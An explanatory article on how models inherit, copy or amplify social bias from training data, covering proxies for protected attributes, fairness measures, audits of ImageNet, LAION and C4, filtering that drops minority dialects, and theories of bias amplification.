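# Bias that models inherit from their training data, and what technical fixes can and cannot do about it

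## What bias in training data means and how a model learns from it

Machine learning derives a decision rule (the model) from examples (the training data) instead of having people write the rule by hand. When the examples describe people, they usually reflect the inequalities of the society that produced them, and a model that fits them well tends to repeat those inequalities in its outputs. This inherited bias matters because organisations use the outputs to make decisions. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, found such decisions already common in lending, hiring and online advertising, and spreading into pretrial detention, child-maltreatment screening and welfare eligibility.

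Hiring is a convenient example. Employers use algorithms throughout recruitment, but *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023) found no settled answer to whether these algorithms can be less biased than the low-tech methods they replace.

### From past cases to predictions

Imagine a firm that wants to predict which applicants will make good programmers. It has records on 100 men and 100 women it hired in the past. Each record contains two features, or facts known when the person applied, which are years of programming and a score out of ten on an entry test. It also contains a label, or recorded outcome, which is whether a supervisor rated the person "good" after a year. Supervisors rated 60 of the men and 40 of the women "good", so the base rate, the share of a group with that outcome, is 60% for men and 40% for women. Four of the records might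 look like this, with the model's eventual output beside them.

| Sex (withheld from the model) | Years of programming | Test mark | Recorded outcome | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 8 | 7 | Good | 0.82 | Good |
| Woman | 2 | 6 | Good | 0.46 | Not good |
| Man | 6 | 5 | Not good | 0.60 | Good |
| Woman | 1 | 4 | Not good | 0.29 | Not good |

To turn the records into scores, a developer first picks a family of formulas. A simple one is score = a × years + b × test mark, with the weights a and b left open. A computer then searches for the weights that bring the scores closest to the recorded outcomes, counting "good" as 1 and "not good" as 0. Closeness is usually measured by the squared error, which is the square of the gap between outcome and score, added up over all 200 people. Suppose the search ends at a = 0.05 and b = 0.06. The woman in the second row then scores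 0.05 × 2 + 0.06 × 6 = 0.46 against an outcome of 1, and adds 0.54², or about 0.29, to the total. Finally, the firm chooses a cut-off of 0.5 and predicts "good" for anyone who scores above it. It hopes that the pattern in the old records will hold for new applicants.

This procedure does not distinguish knowledge from prejudice. In the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) compare two patterns a model might learn, that smoking is associated with cancer and that girls like pink. Learning either one lowers the model's error on the training examples. Recognizing the second as a stereotype to avoid requires social norms and moral judgment, which are not part of the squared error.

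The firm left sex out of its formula, but its predictions can still depend on it. The age at which people start programming correlates with gender, as Barocas and colleagues point out, so years of programming carry information about sex as well as skill. Such a feature is a proxy for a protected attribute, a trait such as sex, race, age or disability on which unequal treatment is commonly forbidden or contested. Deleting every proxy is rarely attractive, because some, like experience, are relevant to the job. Deleting only the obvious ones would not be enough, because many weak proxies can together predict sex well. If features follow a bell curve, vary independently, and differ on average between men and women by only a fifth of a standard deviation, one of them identifies a person's sex correctly 54% of the time, and a hundred together do so 84% of the time. Given a browsing history or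 a long application form, the fitting procedure can combine features into a close substitute for the missing column.

### Three meanings of one word

In statistics, an estimate is biased if it misses the true value in one direction on average. If a delivery company's predicted arrival times always run a few hours early, its estimates are biased. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (Dehdashtian, He and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a pollster who reaches people only through their workplaces and so misses the unemployed. "Bias" can also mean a difference between groups, without implying error or blame, as when 60% of men and 40% of women get a good rating. In public argument, it usually means an unjust difference.

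People can agree on the figures and still disagree about whether a system is biased, because figures alone may not show whether a skew is unjust. Amazon offered free same-day delivery only in certain neighbourhoods, and a 2016 investigation found that in many US cities the service reached white residents at more than double the rate for Black residents. Amazon replied that it had chosen the areas based on cost and efficiency and that race was not a factor. Barocas and colleagues observe that a service favouring postcodes with an odd last digit would have caused no similar outcry. The racial pattern was objectionable because of the history of segregation behind it, which a delivery database does not record.

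Data can therefore be accurate and still record an injustice. If the firm's supervisors judged everyone perfectly, the 20-point gap in ratings would reflect a real gap in performance. But the women may have performed less well because managers gave them the worst projects, colleagues shut them out, or their schools had taught them less. The 200 records could look exactly the same if the supervisors had been prejudiced instead, but the remedy would be different. Better ratings would correct for prejudiced supervisors, while in a hostile workplace even perfect ratings would only record the harm to women's performance. Mitchell and colleagues make the same point about crime, arguing that even a flawless count of crimes would be free of bias only in the statistical sense, because crime rates reflect social conditions and decisions about what to define as a crime.

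### Where bias enters

In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) object to the common claim that "data is biased" because it treats a dataset as separate from the process that produced it. They identify seven sources of harm: historical, representation, measurement, aggregation, learning, evaluation and deployment bias. They motivate the framework with a story of two colleagues. One builds a model to detect heart attacks, finds that it misses too many cases in women, and improves it by adding records of more women. The other builds a model to rate job applicants from their résumés and past human ratings, finds that it marks women down, and adds records of more women, but sees no change. More data helped the medical model because it had too few examples of women, but it didn't help the hiring model because the human ratings it learned to predict were faulty,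 including those in the new records.

History can skew a model even when sampling and measurement are perfect. Word embeddings, for example, represent words as lists of numbers computed from large bodies of text. They place "nurse" nearer to words for women and "engineer" nearer to words for men, and embeddings built from one decade's text reflect that decade's biases.

Representation concerns who is in the sample. The developer may draw on the wrong population, for example by training a model on data from Boston and using it in Indianapolis. The sampling may also be uneven. Boston's Street Bump app collected pothole reports from smartphones, so it received the most reports from wealthier districts, where more people owned one. Even a perfectly representative sample can contain too little data on a small group. If pregnant people make up 5% of the adults in a medical dataset, the model has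 few examples of them to learn from. Hiring data also have a problem that statisticians call selective labels. The firm never rated the people it turned away, so its records cannot show how they would have performed. A developer can assume that the pattern found among hired people also applies to rejected applicants, or that the earlier rejections were right, but Mitchell and colleagues think such assumptions are unlikely to hold.

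The choice of what to measure can also bias the data. Employers and lenders can directly observe few of the things they care about, so they use recorded quantities as stand-ins. (Suresh and Guttag call these stand-ins proxies too, in a different sense of the word.) Bias arises when a stand-in tracks the real quantity differently for different groups. If inspectors watch one factory more closely than another, the workers there will seem to make more mistakes. Lenders' files that count only bank loans understate the reliability of immigrants who borrowed and repaid informally.

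Label bias is an error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups, so that the model learns the wrong target. It is more worrying than an error in a feature, which may not distort the predictions. An error in the outcome is certain to distort them, because the model is trained to predict the recorded outcome as if it were true. Replacing a supervisor's opinion with a measure that seems more objective, such as sales closed, only partly helps, because customers' prejudices also affect sales.

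Training one model on data from different groups can cause errors even when the labels are correct. Researchers studying Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago hired people from the community to interpret the posts, and found that some phrases that would be taken as threats elsewhere were lyrics by a local rapper. A single model for all of Twitter would misclassify them. Such a model may fit only the largest group well, or fit no group well.

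Bias can also enter after the data is collected, when a model is tested or used. A developer may test a model on a benchmark that includes too few of the people it fails. Images of dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of two common face benchmarks, so poor results on those images would not lower the overall score much. An institution may also use a model for a purpose its makers did not plan. For example, courts have used tools designed to predict reoffending to help set the length of sentences. Similarly, a manager at the firm might begin using its model's scores to set starting salaries.

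### Inherited, amplified and introduced bias

Dehdashtian and colleagues write that training data and the fitting procedure can "induce, propagate, or magnify" biases. If a model trained on the hiring records predicts "good" for 60% of men and 40% of women, it has inherited the 20-point gap in the ratings. If it predicts "good" for 70% of men and 30% of women, it has doubled the gap to 40 points. This is called bias amplification, and it can happen because a cut-off turns small differences in score into yes-or-no answers.

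Bias can also come from design choices with no matching skew in any data. The body mass index, weight divided by the square of height, is a risk score that doesn't need to be fitted to examples, and it overstates risk for tall people because of how the formula scales with height. In machine learning, the choice is often about what to optimise. Engineers compress models to reduce the cost of running them, but a compressed model with limited capacity keeps what it learned about frequent patterns and loses accuracy on rare ones. Some training methods that protect privacy by limiting what a model can reveal about any one record similarly reduce accuracy for under-represented groups. Suresh and Guttag class both as learning bias. This overlaps with inherited bias, since compression harms groups that were already scarce in the data, and either more examples or a larger model might have prevented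 the harm.

### Three ways to measure fairness

A fairness measure is a formula that compares a model's decisions or errors between groups. Researchers have proposed dozens, which Barocas and colleagues reduce to three basic types. Suppose the firm runs its model on the 200 records (a careful developer would use records that weren't used to fit the model) and gets these results.

| | Men | Women |
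|---|---|---|
| Rated good by supervisors | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Predicted good | 60 | 40 |
| Predicted good and rated good | 48 | 32 |
| Selection rate | 60% | 40% |
| Good workers the model misses | 12 of 60 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Others it wrongly selects | 12 of 40 (30%) | 8 of 60 (13%) |
| Positive predictions that are right | 48 of 60 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |

Equal selection rates, also known as demographic parity, require the same share of each group to receive the positive prediction: P(predicted good | man) = P(predicted good | woman). The model fails this test because it predicts "good" for 60% of men and 40% of women. The ratio of the two rates is 0.67. In US employment law, a ratio below about 0.8 may be enough to start a lawsuit, though the employer is liable only if the disparity is also unjustified or avoidable. The measure doesn't depend on which members of each group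 are selected, so a company could satisfy it by choosing men carefully and women at random, then cite the women's poorer results as a reason to hire fewer of them.

Equal error rates require the model to make each kind of mistake equally often in both groups, among people with the same recorded outcome. The model here meets that standard for only one kind of mistake. It misses a fifth of the workers rated "good" among both men and women, but a man rated "not good" by supervisors is more than twice as likely to get through as a woman with the same rating. Critics object that when base rates differ, even the most accurate possible model will generally have unequal error rates, and that forcing them to match makes the model worse for some people. Defenders answer that the measure shows whom the mistakes harm.

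Positive predictions are equally reliable if a predicted "good" is right equally often for men and for women. The model meets this standard, at 80% for both. A stricter version for scores requires that, among people with the same score, the same proportion turn out good in each group. Ordinary fitting often achieves this. In *Classification*, the third chapter of the textbook, Barocas and colleagues fitted a standard model to census data on income from California, Texas and Florida, and its scores were about equally reliable for white, Black and Asian residents and for both sexes. An employer who cites equally reliable scores as proof of fairness may therefore be citing only a result of ordinary fitting.

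The same predictions therefore fail the first measure, partly fail the second and pass the third. When base rates differ, generally no adjustment will satisfy all three.

The second and third measures also depend on the recorded outcome being right. If supervisors had wrongly rated 20 good women "not good", 60 women would in fact be good. The model selected only eight women rated "not good", so it must have passed over at least 12 of those 20, in addition to the eight it missed among the women rated good. The true miss rate for women would then be between 33% (20 in 60) and 47% (28 in 60), but the table would still show 20%. Equal selection rates avoid this problem because they don't use the label, but all three measures cover only the people in the records. If the firm advertised its jobs mainly where men would see them, none would reflect the effect on who applied.

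### Harms of allocation and harms of representation

All three measures are based on counts of decisions, but biased models can also do harm without making a decision about anyone. In a 2017 keynote reported by Gizmodo, the Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford distinguished allocative harm, in which a system withholds an opportunity or resource from a group, from representational harm, in which it demeans or stereotypes a group. Refusing someone a job, a loan or release on bail is an allocative harm. Representational harms include Google's photo app labelling pictures of Black Americans as "gorillas", and translation programs rendering a gender-neutral Turkish pronoun as "he" or "she" according to the occupation in the sentence.

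Researchers have studied allocative harm more, partly because its effects are immediate and partly because it is easier to put into a formula. A firm can count the women it turned down, but there is no similar count of the harm to people who keep seeing their group mislabelled or portrayed only in certain jobs. Barocas and colleagues expect that harm to develop slowly, by affecting how people see themselves and each other. One system can also contribute to both kinds of harm. A language model that associates "engineer" with men does not by itself deny anyone a job, but an employer who uses it to sort résumés may reject women because of that association.

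## Audits of training datasets

Researchers can look for the sources of these harms by auditing the training data. They read the labels, count who appears, or run a classifier over a sample when the dataset is too large to read. The best-known audits examine images and text that developers scraped from the web, the kind of data used to train most image and language models.

### Labels for people

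ImageNet, first presented in 2009, holds 14 million images sorted under 21,841 nouns. Its makers took the nouns from WordNet, a database of English words begun at Princeton in the 1980s. They ran each noun through image search engines and paid online workers to confirm that the pictures matched. The nouns included 2,832 for kinds of people. In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen read through these and found "bad person", "hypocrite" and many slurs alongside "trumpeter" and "tennis pro". A picture of a child in sunglasses was labelled "failure, loser". Crawford and Paglen also trained a model on the person images alone and put it online as ImageNet Roulette, which gave similar labels to visitors' photographs. Reading labels this way shows that offensive ones exist but doesn't measure how common they are.

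In *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), Yang, Qinami and colleagues, including members of the original ImageNet team, audited ImageNet's 2,832 labels for people. Twelve graduate students marked a label "unsafe" if it was offensive in itself, as a slur is, or likely to offend when misapplied, as a religion or sexual orientation might be. They marked 1,593 labels, which covered about 600,000 images. Online workers then rated how easily each of the other 1,239 labels called up a mental picture, on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 158 averaged 4 or more.

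The low-scoring labels matter because image search favors distinctive pictures. Nobody can reliably tell from a photograph that a person is Bahamian, but a search for the word returns pictures of people in traditional costume, for example, and the workers approve them. A model trained on those pictures then learns to recognize Bahamians by the costume. The rating misses some labels with this problem. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5, presumably because people with daughters picture them easily, although nothing visible makes someone a daughter.

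Yang and colleagues also had workers record the apparent sex, skin colour and age of people in 13,900 images, 100 from each of 139 surviving labels. Women were under-represented overall. On average, only 6.2% of a label's images showed someone with dark skin, but the share was much higher for some labels, including "rapper" (66.4%) and "basketball player" (34.5%).

The ImageNet team released a cleaned version in 2021. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, found that it still contained 25,593 images from the deleted labels, now filed under other labels. Some had moved from "cover girl" to "G-string". Of the 65 models they checked in a public library, all trained on versions of the full dataset, only one used the cleaned version, although 20 dated from after its release. Much research, however, uses a subset of 1,000 categories, which the cleanup left unchanged (ImageNet,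 2021). Only three of those categories are for people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), so models trained on the subset alone were never exposed to the worst labels. Crawford and Paglen welcomed the removals but, in a statement to The Art Newspaper (2019), doubted how far "technical de-biasing" would resolve the deeper issues.

WordNet's nouns also brought offensive labels into 80 Million Tiny Images, a 2006 collection of thumbnails. Researchers fed more than 53,000 of the nouns to search engines and downloaded the results automatically, according to Silicon Republic's *80m images used to train AI pulled*. *Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) counted the images filed under a selection of offensive nouns. Nearly 2,000 were labelled with the N-word, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*. After press coverage, the creators withdrew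 the collection, apologised and asked other researchers to delete their copies. In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), they said they did not try to clean the collection because its 80 million images were too many to inspect and, at 32 by 32 pixels, often too small for a person to recognise.

### Hateful captions at two dataset sizes

LAION-400M contains roughly 400 million images and LAION-2B-en roughly 2 billion, each paired with its alt text, the short description that a web page supplies for a picture. Both datasets come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on datasets in the same family.

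Some developers have argued that a dataset's size makes up for bad examples in it. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) tested this by sampling 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the larger LAION-2B-en. An open-source classifier scored each caption from 0 to 1 for hateful, targeted and aggressive language, and a caption failed if any score exceeded 0.5. The failure rate was 0.298% in the smaller set and 0.344% in the larger, a relative rise of about 15%. (The paper reports a more cautious 12%, which compares the nearest ends of the two confidence intervals.) At that rate, about 8 million captions in the larger set would fail.

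The difference is too large to be due to chance in samples of this size, but the growth of the dataset may not be the cause. LAION kept only image-caption pairs that a model scored as matching, and it lowered the minimum score from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger dataset. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that this looser filter could account for some of the rise. Separating the two causes would require comparing a large and a small dataset built with the same threshold. The classifier's scores are also debatable. It gave a hate score of 0.90 to a headline claiming that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, which some readers would call hostile politics rather than hate speech.

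The comparison shows that more data did not lower the proportion of hateful captions. LAION's safety score also missed some of them, because it rates only the image. Among captions whose images passed, 0.24% were still rated hateful, and some described sexual violence against women alongside an inoffensive photograph.

### How cleaning removes people

Developers usually filter web text before training models on it, and filtering can introduce a skew that the raw text did not have. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a filtered copy of one month of Common Crawl from 2019 and has been used to train several large language models. One of its filters discards every page that contains any word on a list of "bad" words, a list originally made to keep a search engine from suggesting those words.

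Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 without the word list and examined the roughly 30 million pages that the list had removed. They grouped a random 100,000 of them by topic. Only 31% fell into largely sexual groups, while other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics. Among words for identities, those for sexual orientations were the most likely to be removed. When the researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", most were the offensive or sexual kind that the list was meant to remove, but 22% of the pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither.

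The word list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. These figures rely on dialect estimates from an existing model fitted to 60 million tweets and US census data.

Those figures depend on the accuracy of the dialect model, which later work casts doubt on. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three linguistically trained native speakers of African American English to read 1,054 texts that the same model had picked out of C4. The readers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts to which the model gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those to which it gave over 90%. Many of the misclassified texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Some of the 42% may therefore have been junk text that a reasonable filter would remove.

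Other filters are meant to select high-quality text. Developers commonly train a classifier on text they consider good, such as Wikipedia, and keep the web pages that resemble it. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) examined a widely used filter of this kind and argued that it encodes a view about whose language is good. A review, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), summarises the paper as finding that such filters tend to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

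Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on equal numbers of web texts that the dialect model classed as African American or White-aligned English. Thirteen were more likely to drop the African American texts. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a model of good writing, so that choice alone cannot explain the pattern. The test also inherits the dialect model's errors. It used texts to which the model gave a probability of at least 80%, and the native speakers had confirmed the dialect in fewer than a third of cases in that range. The researchers also ran the filters on transcripts of real conversations, but compared these only with song lyrics and tweets in the same dialect. How the filters treat everyday African American English, compared with similar White-aligned English, is therefore less certain than the count of thirteen suggests.

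*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited C4's word list, which is still a standard filter, and three other filters on a 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, C4's list flagged 61.4% of those that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. For transgender and cisgender people, the rates were 76.8% and 48.5%. The rates look high because they exclude sentences that no filter flagged, so they do not show how often the list would remove an ordinary sentence about a woman. A list of racist and misogynistic slurs flagged a smaller share of transgender mentions (3.5%) than cisgender ones (5.7%), because it lacks slurs aimed at transgender people.

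Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, including a review that praised a film's drag queen character. But the sample was chosen to include many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, and two readers cannot represent the public. The percentage is therefore better evidence that the filters remove too much than of how much they wrongly remove.

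Developers use automatic scorers to select better-looking pictures for training image generators, and critics have suspected these scorers of treating light skin as a mark of quality. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) attributes the scorers' preferences to image fidelity instead. It warns that simple audits with synthetic images get the direction and size of the bias wrong, and recommends testing scorers by changing one attribute at a time in a real photograph.

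### Who is missing

Some groups' writing was scarce in the crawl even before filtering. In C4, African American English made up about 0.11% of pages before filtering by the word list and 0.07% after. Deas and colleagues measured the dialect's share in 12 collections of text, mostly English, that developers use or intend for training. Some of their results appear below.

| Collection | Example of a model trained on it | Pages classed as African American English |
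|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (lightly filtered) | None named | 0.18% |
| Dolma | OLMo | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon | 0.12% |
| C4 | T5 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | None named | 0.03% |
| RedPajama | OpenLlama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu (strictly filtered for educational text) | None named | 0.0009% |

The native speakers rejected more than half of the texts they checked, so the true shares may be even lower, unless the dialect model also misses many genuine examples. Even among the C4 texts in which the speakers found features of the dialect, they thought 51% were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements. The speakers also judged more than a quarter of the texts inappropriate for a model to produce, but they agreed with one another so little that this figure is weak evidence.

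The geographic distribution is just as lopsided. Dodge and colleagues located the servers behind 175,000 pages from C4 and found 51.3% in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. A server's location is only a rough guide to an author's, since many sites rent space abroad, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap this large. C4's makers also filtered out other languages by keeping only pages that a language detector rated at least 99% likely to be English. Such detectors can exclude English speakers too. The language filters that Deas and colleagues tested gave lower scores to African American English.

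*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) used automatic labelling to mark the people in that dataset's images. It found considerably more male than female content, and few people whom the labelling classed as Southeast Asian, Latino or Middle Eastern. However, the labelling could not assign a race or ethnicity in more than half of the boxes drawn around people. Any count of which racial or ethnic groups are missing therefore relies on the clearer cases, and on a labelling model that may have biases of its own.

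### Datasets that outsiders cannot open

All of these audits depended on someone releasing the data. Deas and colleagues could not examine the text behind GPT-4o or Llama 3, so they chose open collections, some of which imitate commercial ones. Birhane and colleagues list closed image collections at Google and OpenAI and complain that the papers introducing the resulting models leave out critical details of the data. Several prominent papers had used Google's JFT-300M by 2020, yet Prabhu and Birhane could not find an official explanation of even its name. Luccioni and Crawford surveyed 65 models, 38 of which used versions of ImageNet that companies had altered internally.

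Findings about C4 or LAION may not hold for the leading commercial models. Their developers may filter more carefully, or may use the same word lists on far more text, and outsiders cannot check which because the training data is secret. Secrecy also protects companies from the criticism that the makers of ImageNet and Tiny Images received for data they had shared. Even published datasets can be hard to audit. LAION-2B-en takes up 6.2 terabytes, and Birhane and colleagues sampled under 1% of its captions because they lacked the computing power for more.

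### From a dataset's contents to a model's behaviour

An audit shows what a model could learn from a dataset, but not whether the model learned it. Dodge and colleagues tried to connect bias in C4 with bias in a model's answers. They put 294,000 questions to UnifiedQA, a question-answering model adapted from one trained on C4. Each question described two people of different ethnicities and asked, for example, which of them was a bad driver. The model's answers favoured "Jewish" and disfavoured "Arab". In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in articles from the New York Times and absent in those from Al Jazeera.

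The model's answers match the skew in the text, but Dodge and colleagues say they have not shown a causal link. The later training that turned the original model into UnifiedQA could also have contributed. Settling the question would require training a second model on the same text with the gap evened out, then asking it the same questions.

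## Why learning from biased data can copy or enlarge the bias

A model can copy a skew in its training data or enlarge it, depending on how it chooses its answers. Suppose a model must label the person in photographs of cooking as a man or a woman, 70% of the training photographs show women, and nothing in any photograph indicates which label is right. The best estimate for each photograph is then a 70% chance of a woman. A model that minimises errors always answers "woman", which raises the share of women from 70% in the data to 100% in its outputs, and it is wrong 30% of the time. A model that answers at random, with a 70% chance of "woman" each time, would match the proportions in the data but be wrong 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7).

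Now add a clue, such as clothing, that points to the person's true sex with probability r. When the clue points to a man, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the person is a woman anyway:

0.7(1 − r) / [0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r]

This is above one half when r is below 0.7. In that range the clue is weaker evidence than the base rate, so the error-minimising model always answers "woman". When r is above 0.7, the model follows the clue. It then answers "woman" for a share r of the women and 1 − r of the men, which is 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4r of all people.

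| Accuracy of the clue (r) | "Woman" answers, error-minimising | Errors | "Woman" answers, sampling | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (useless) | 100% | 30% | 70% | 42% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 30% | 70% | 41% |
| 0.8 | 62% | 20% | 70% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 10% | 70% | 17% |
| 1 (perfect) | 70% | 0% | 70% | 0% |

At r = 0.8 the error-minimising model labels fewer people as women than the data does, because it mislabels a fifth of each sex and the data contains more women than men. So the same data can lead a model to amplify, copy or reduce the skew, depending on how uncertain the model is and on the decision rule that turns its probabilities into answers.

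### Decision rules in generative models

A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and the developer or user chooses how to pick from them. As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, "greedy" decoding always takes the likeliest word, while a temperature setting adjusts the probabilities before a random draw. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A 70–30 split stays the same at T = 1, becomes 84–16 at T = 0.5, and reaches about 99–1 at T = 0.2. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) found that, in all six settings tested, a lower temperature put more of the probability on the five most common travel destinations.

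Image generators have similar settings. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) kept trained models fixed and varied how strongly the requested category steered the picture. Weak steering produced less bias than the training data, and strong steering produced more. When they asked Stable Diffusion for portraits of a lawyer, the share that fitted the gender stereotype ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%, depending on how many steps the program took to turn random noise into an image. They did not estimate the share of lawyer pictures in the training data that fitted the stereotype, so this test shows that the number of steps affects bias but not which values amplify it.

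The cooking calculation assumes that the model has learned the true probabilities and that new pictures resemble the old ones. Both assumptions hold less well for large generative models, because developers tune them further after the first training and people ask them for things that no training example matches. These models can also pick up a skew from examples in a prompt, without further training. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) found that when language models generated tables of records from such examples, a group's share in the output rose linearly with its share in the examples.

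Large models do not always enlarge a skew. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared ten language models with real-world data and found amplification in 15–44% of the effects it measured. The models weakened or reversed some of the others. For example, US survey data show slightly less marijuana use among minorities than among otherwise similar people in the majority, but the model Gemma 3 27B reversed this difference. Because the comparison used survey data rather than training text, it does not show whether Gemma distorted its training text or copied a stereotype already in it.

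### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

A proxy that has no bearing on the outcome can still carry bias into a model. In the earlier example, a firm's supervisors rated 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women "good" programmers. We will assume that the gap comes entirely from prejudice, and that the only feature besides sex is whether a person began programming before age 15.

| | Men | Women | Both |
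|---|---|---|---|
| Began early | 48 of 80 rated good | 8 of 20 rated good | 56 of 100 |
| Began late | 12 of 20 rated good | 32 of 80 rated good | 44 of 100 |

Whether they start early or late, 60% of men and 40% of women get a good rating, so starting early doesn't help predict the rating once sex is known. A model that uses sex and predicts "good" whenever the chance is above one half would select every man and no women. If the firm deletes the column for sex, the model has only the totals on the right to learn from. In those totals, early starters have a 56% chance of a good rating and late starters a 44% chance, so the model selects the early starters, who make up 80% of the men and 20% of the women. Deleting the column narrows the gap in selection from 100 points to 60, which is still three times the 20-point gap in ratings. Adding more proxies for sex would widen the selection gap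 back towards 100.

Deleting a sensitive attribute can also make outcomes worse. In a worked hiring example, Gradient Institute's *Ignorance isn't bliss* reports that removing gender and leaving only experience lowered a model's accuracy from 77% to 74% and reduced the share of women among those selected. This can happen when women who have taken career breaks perform as well as men with more years of experience, because a model given only years of experience cannot adjust for the difference.

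In a language model's training text, names, pronouns, dialect and subject matter all carry information about sex and race. Developers can't delete this information as they would a column in a table, and many of these features are also part of what the model is supposed to learn.

### Weak clues and scarce data

The cooking model amplified the skew even though it had the true probabilities. In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) call this kind of amplification unavoidable and distinguish it from a second kind that comes from faulty learning. They measure both as the share of cases a model predicts to be positive minus the share that actually are positive.

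For unavoidable amplification, meaning amplification that can't be removed without losing accuracy, they derived a formula that applies when the features follow bell curves and vary independently within each class. The amplification depends only on the base rate and on how far apart the two classes' averages are, relative to the spread of the features. If 75% of cases are positive and the averages are half a standard deviation apart, the most accurate classifier predicts "positive" about 99% of the time. If the classes are equally common, it predicts each half the time. A developer could use a different decision rule and accept more errors. This loss of accuracy is separate from the conflicts between fairness measures that arise when base rates differ.

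To isolate the second kind, Leino and colleagues simulated data with equally common classes, where the best classifier has no skew. Each class had one strong feature pointing to it, and one class also had many weak features, each only slightly informative. They trained a standard classifier by stochastic gradient descent, a method that adjusts the weights in small steps, using a few examples at a time. When examples were scarce, the method gave the weak features too much weight. One such error would hardly matter, but all the weak features pointed to the same class, so the model predicted that class too often. In the kitchen example, this would be like having a hundred details of décor that are each weakly associated with women, and few that are associated with men.

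The effect shrank as the training set grew from 100 examples to 1,000. One type of linear classifier showed the bias when fitted by stochastic gradient descent but showed little of it when fitted by another algorithm. This suggests that the training procedure combines with the lopsided features to cause the bias.

Leino and colleagues also ran tests on real data. A neural network trained to label celebrity photographs as "attractive" or not gave the positive label 7.7 percentage points too often, although the two labels were almost equally common. Removing the weaker features from its final layer cut the excess to 0.2 points and slightly improved accuracy, so most of the bias had been avoidable. On a colon-cancer dataset, though, the same method only reduced the excess from 23.1 points to 22.6. Most of the datasets covered subjects such as tumours, birds or frogs, so they are better evidence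 for the mechanism than for how much social bias it causes.

The theory describes a model that chooses between two classes using a weighted sum of features, which is far simpler than what a large language model does. Still, small groups can be scarce even in training data that covers a large part of the web, as African American English is in C4, and a model may rely too heavily on weak associations when it has few examples of a group.

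### Model size and error gaps between groups

*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) examines whether training one model on two groups together widens the gap in error between them. It divides the gap under a shared model by the gap when each group has its own model, and counts a ratio above 1 as amplification. If separate models have errors of 10 and 12, and a shared model has errors of 9 and 13, the gap has grown from 2 to 4 and the ratio is 2. This differs from a skew in outputs, since a model can become less accurate for one group without predicting any outcome more often.

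In their mathematical setting, each person's outcome is a weighted sum of features plus random noise. The groups may differ in size, in the spread of their features, in the true weights, and in the amount of noise in their labels. The model is fitted by ridge regression, which minimises

average squared error + λ × (sum of squared weights).

The second term is a regularisation penalty that discourages large weights, and λ sets its strength. To account for model size, the theory uses a model that passes the features through a fixed layer of random mixtures, then fits one weight to each mixture. The number of mixtures stands for the size of a simple neural network. Subramonian and colleagues derive formulas for each group's error that become exact as the numbers of examples, features and mixtures all grow in fixed proportion.

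Their formulas allow for group imbalance, but the ratio can exceed 1, meaning the model amplifies bias, even when the groups are the same size and no feature is misleading. Bell and Sagun had earlier found this in experiments. In the case that Subramonian and colleagues worked through, the two groups had different true weights, but a shared model has only one set of weights to fit both. In another case, some irrelevant features varied only in the minority group. The shared model's error for the minority could then peak at certain model sizes, and part of the gap between the groups could remain however large the model became.

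When there are more features than examples, the ratio peaks when the model has as many weights as there are examples, which is roughly the size at which it can first fit every training example, including the noise. In larger models the ratio falls, but it levels off above 1. A large model amplifies bias most when the number of features is close to the number of examples.

A strong regularisation penalty keeps the ratio near 1. As the penalty weakens, the ratio generally rises above 1 in models with more weights than training examples and falls below 1 in smaller models. Longer training acts roughly like a weaker penalty, so stopping early could prevent some amplification.

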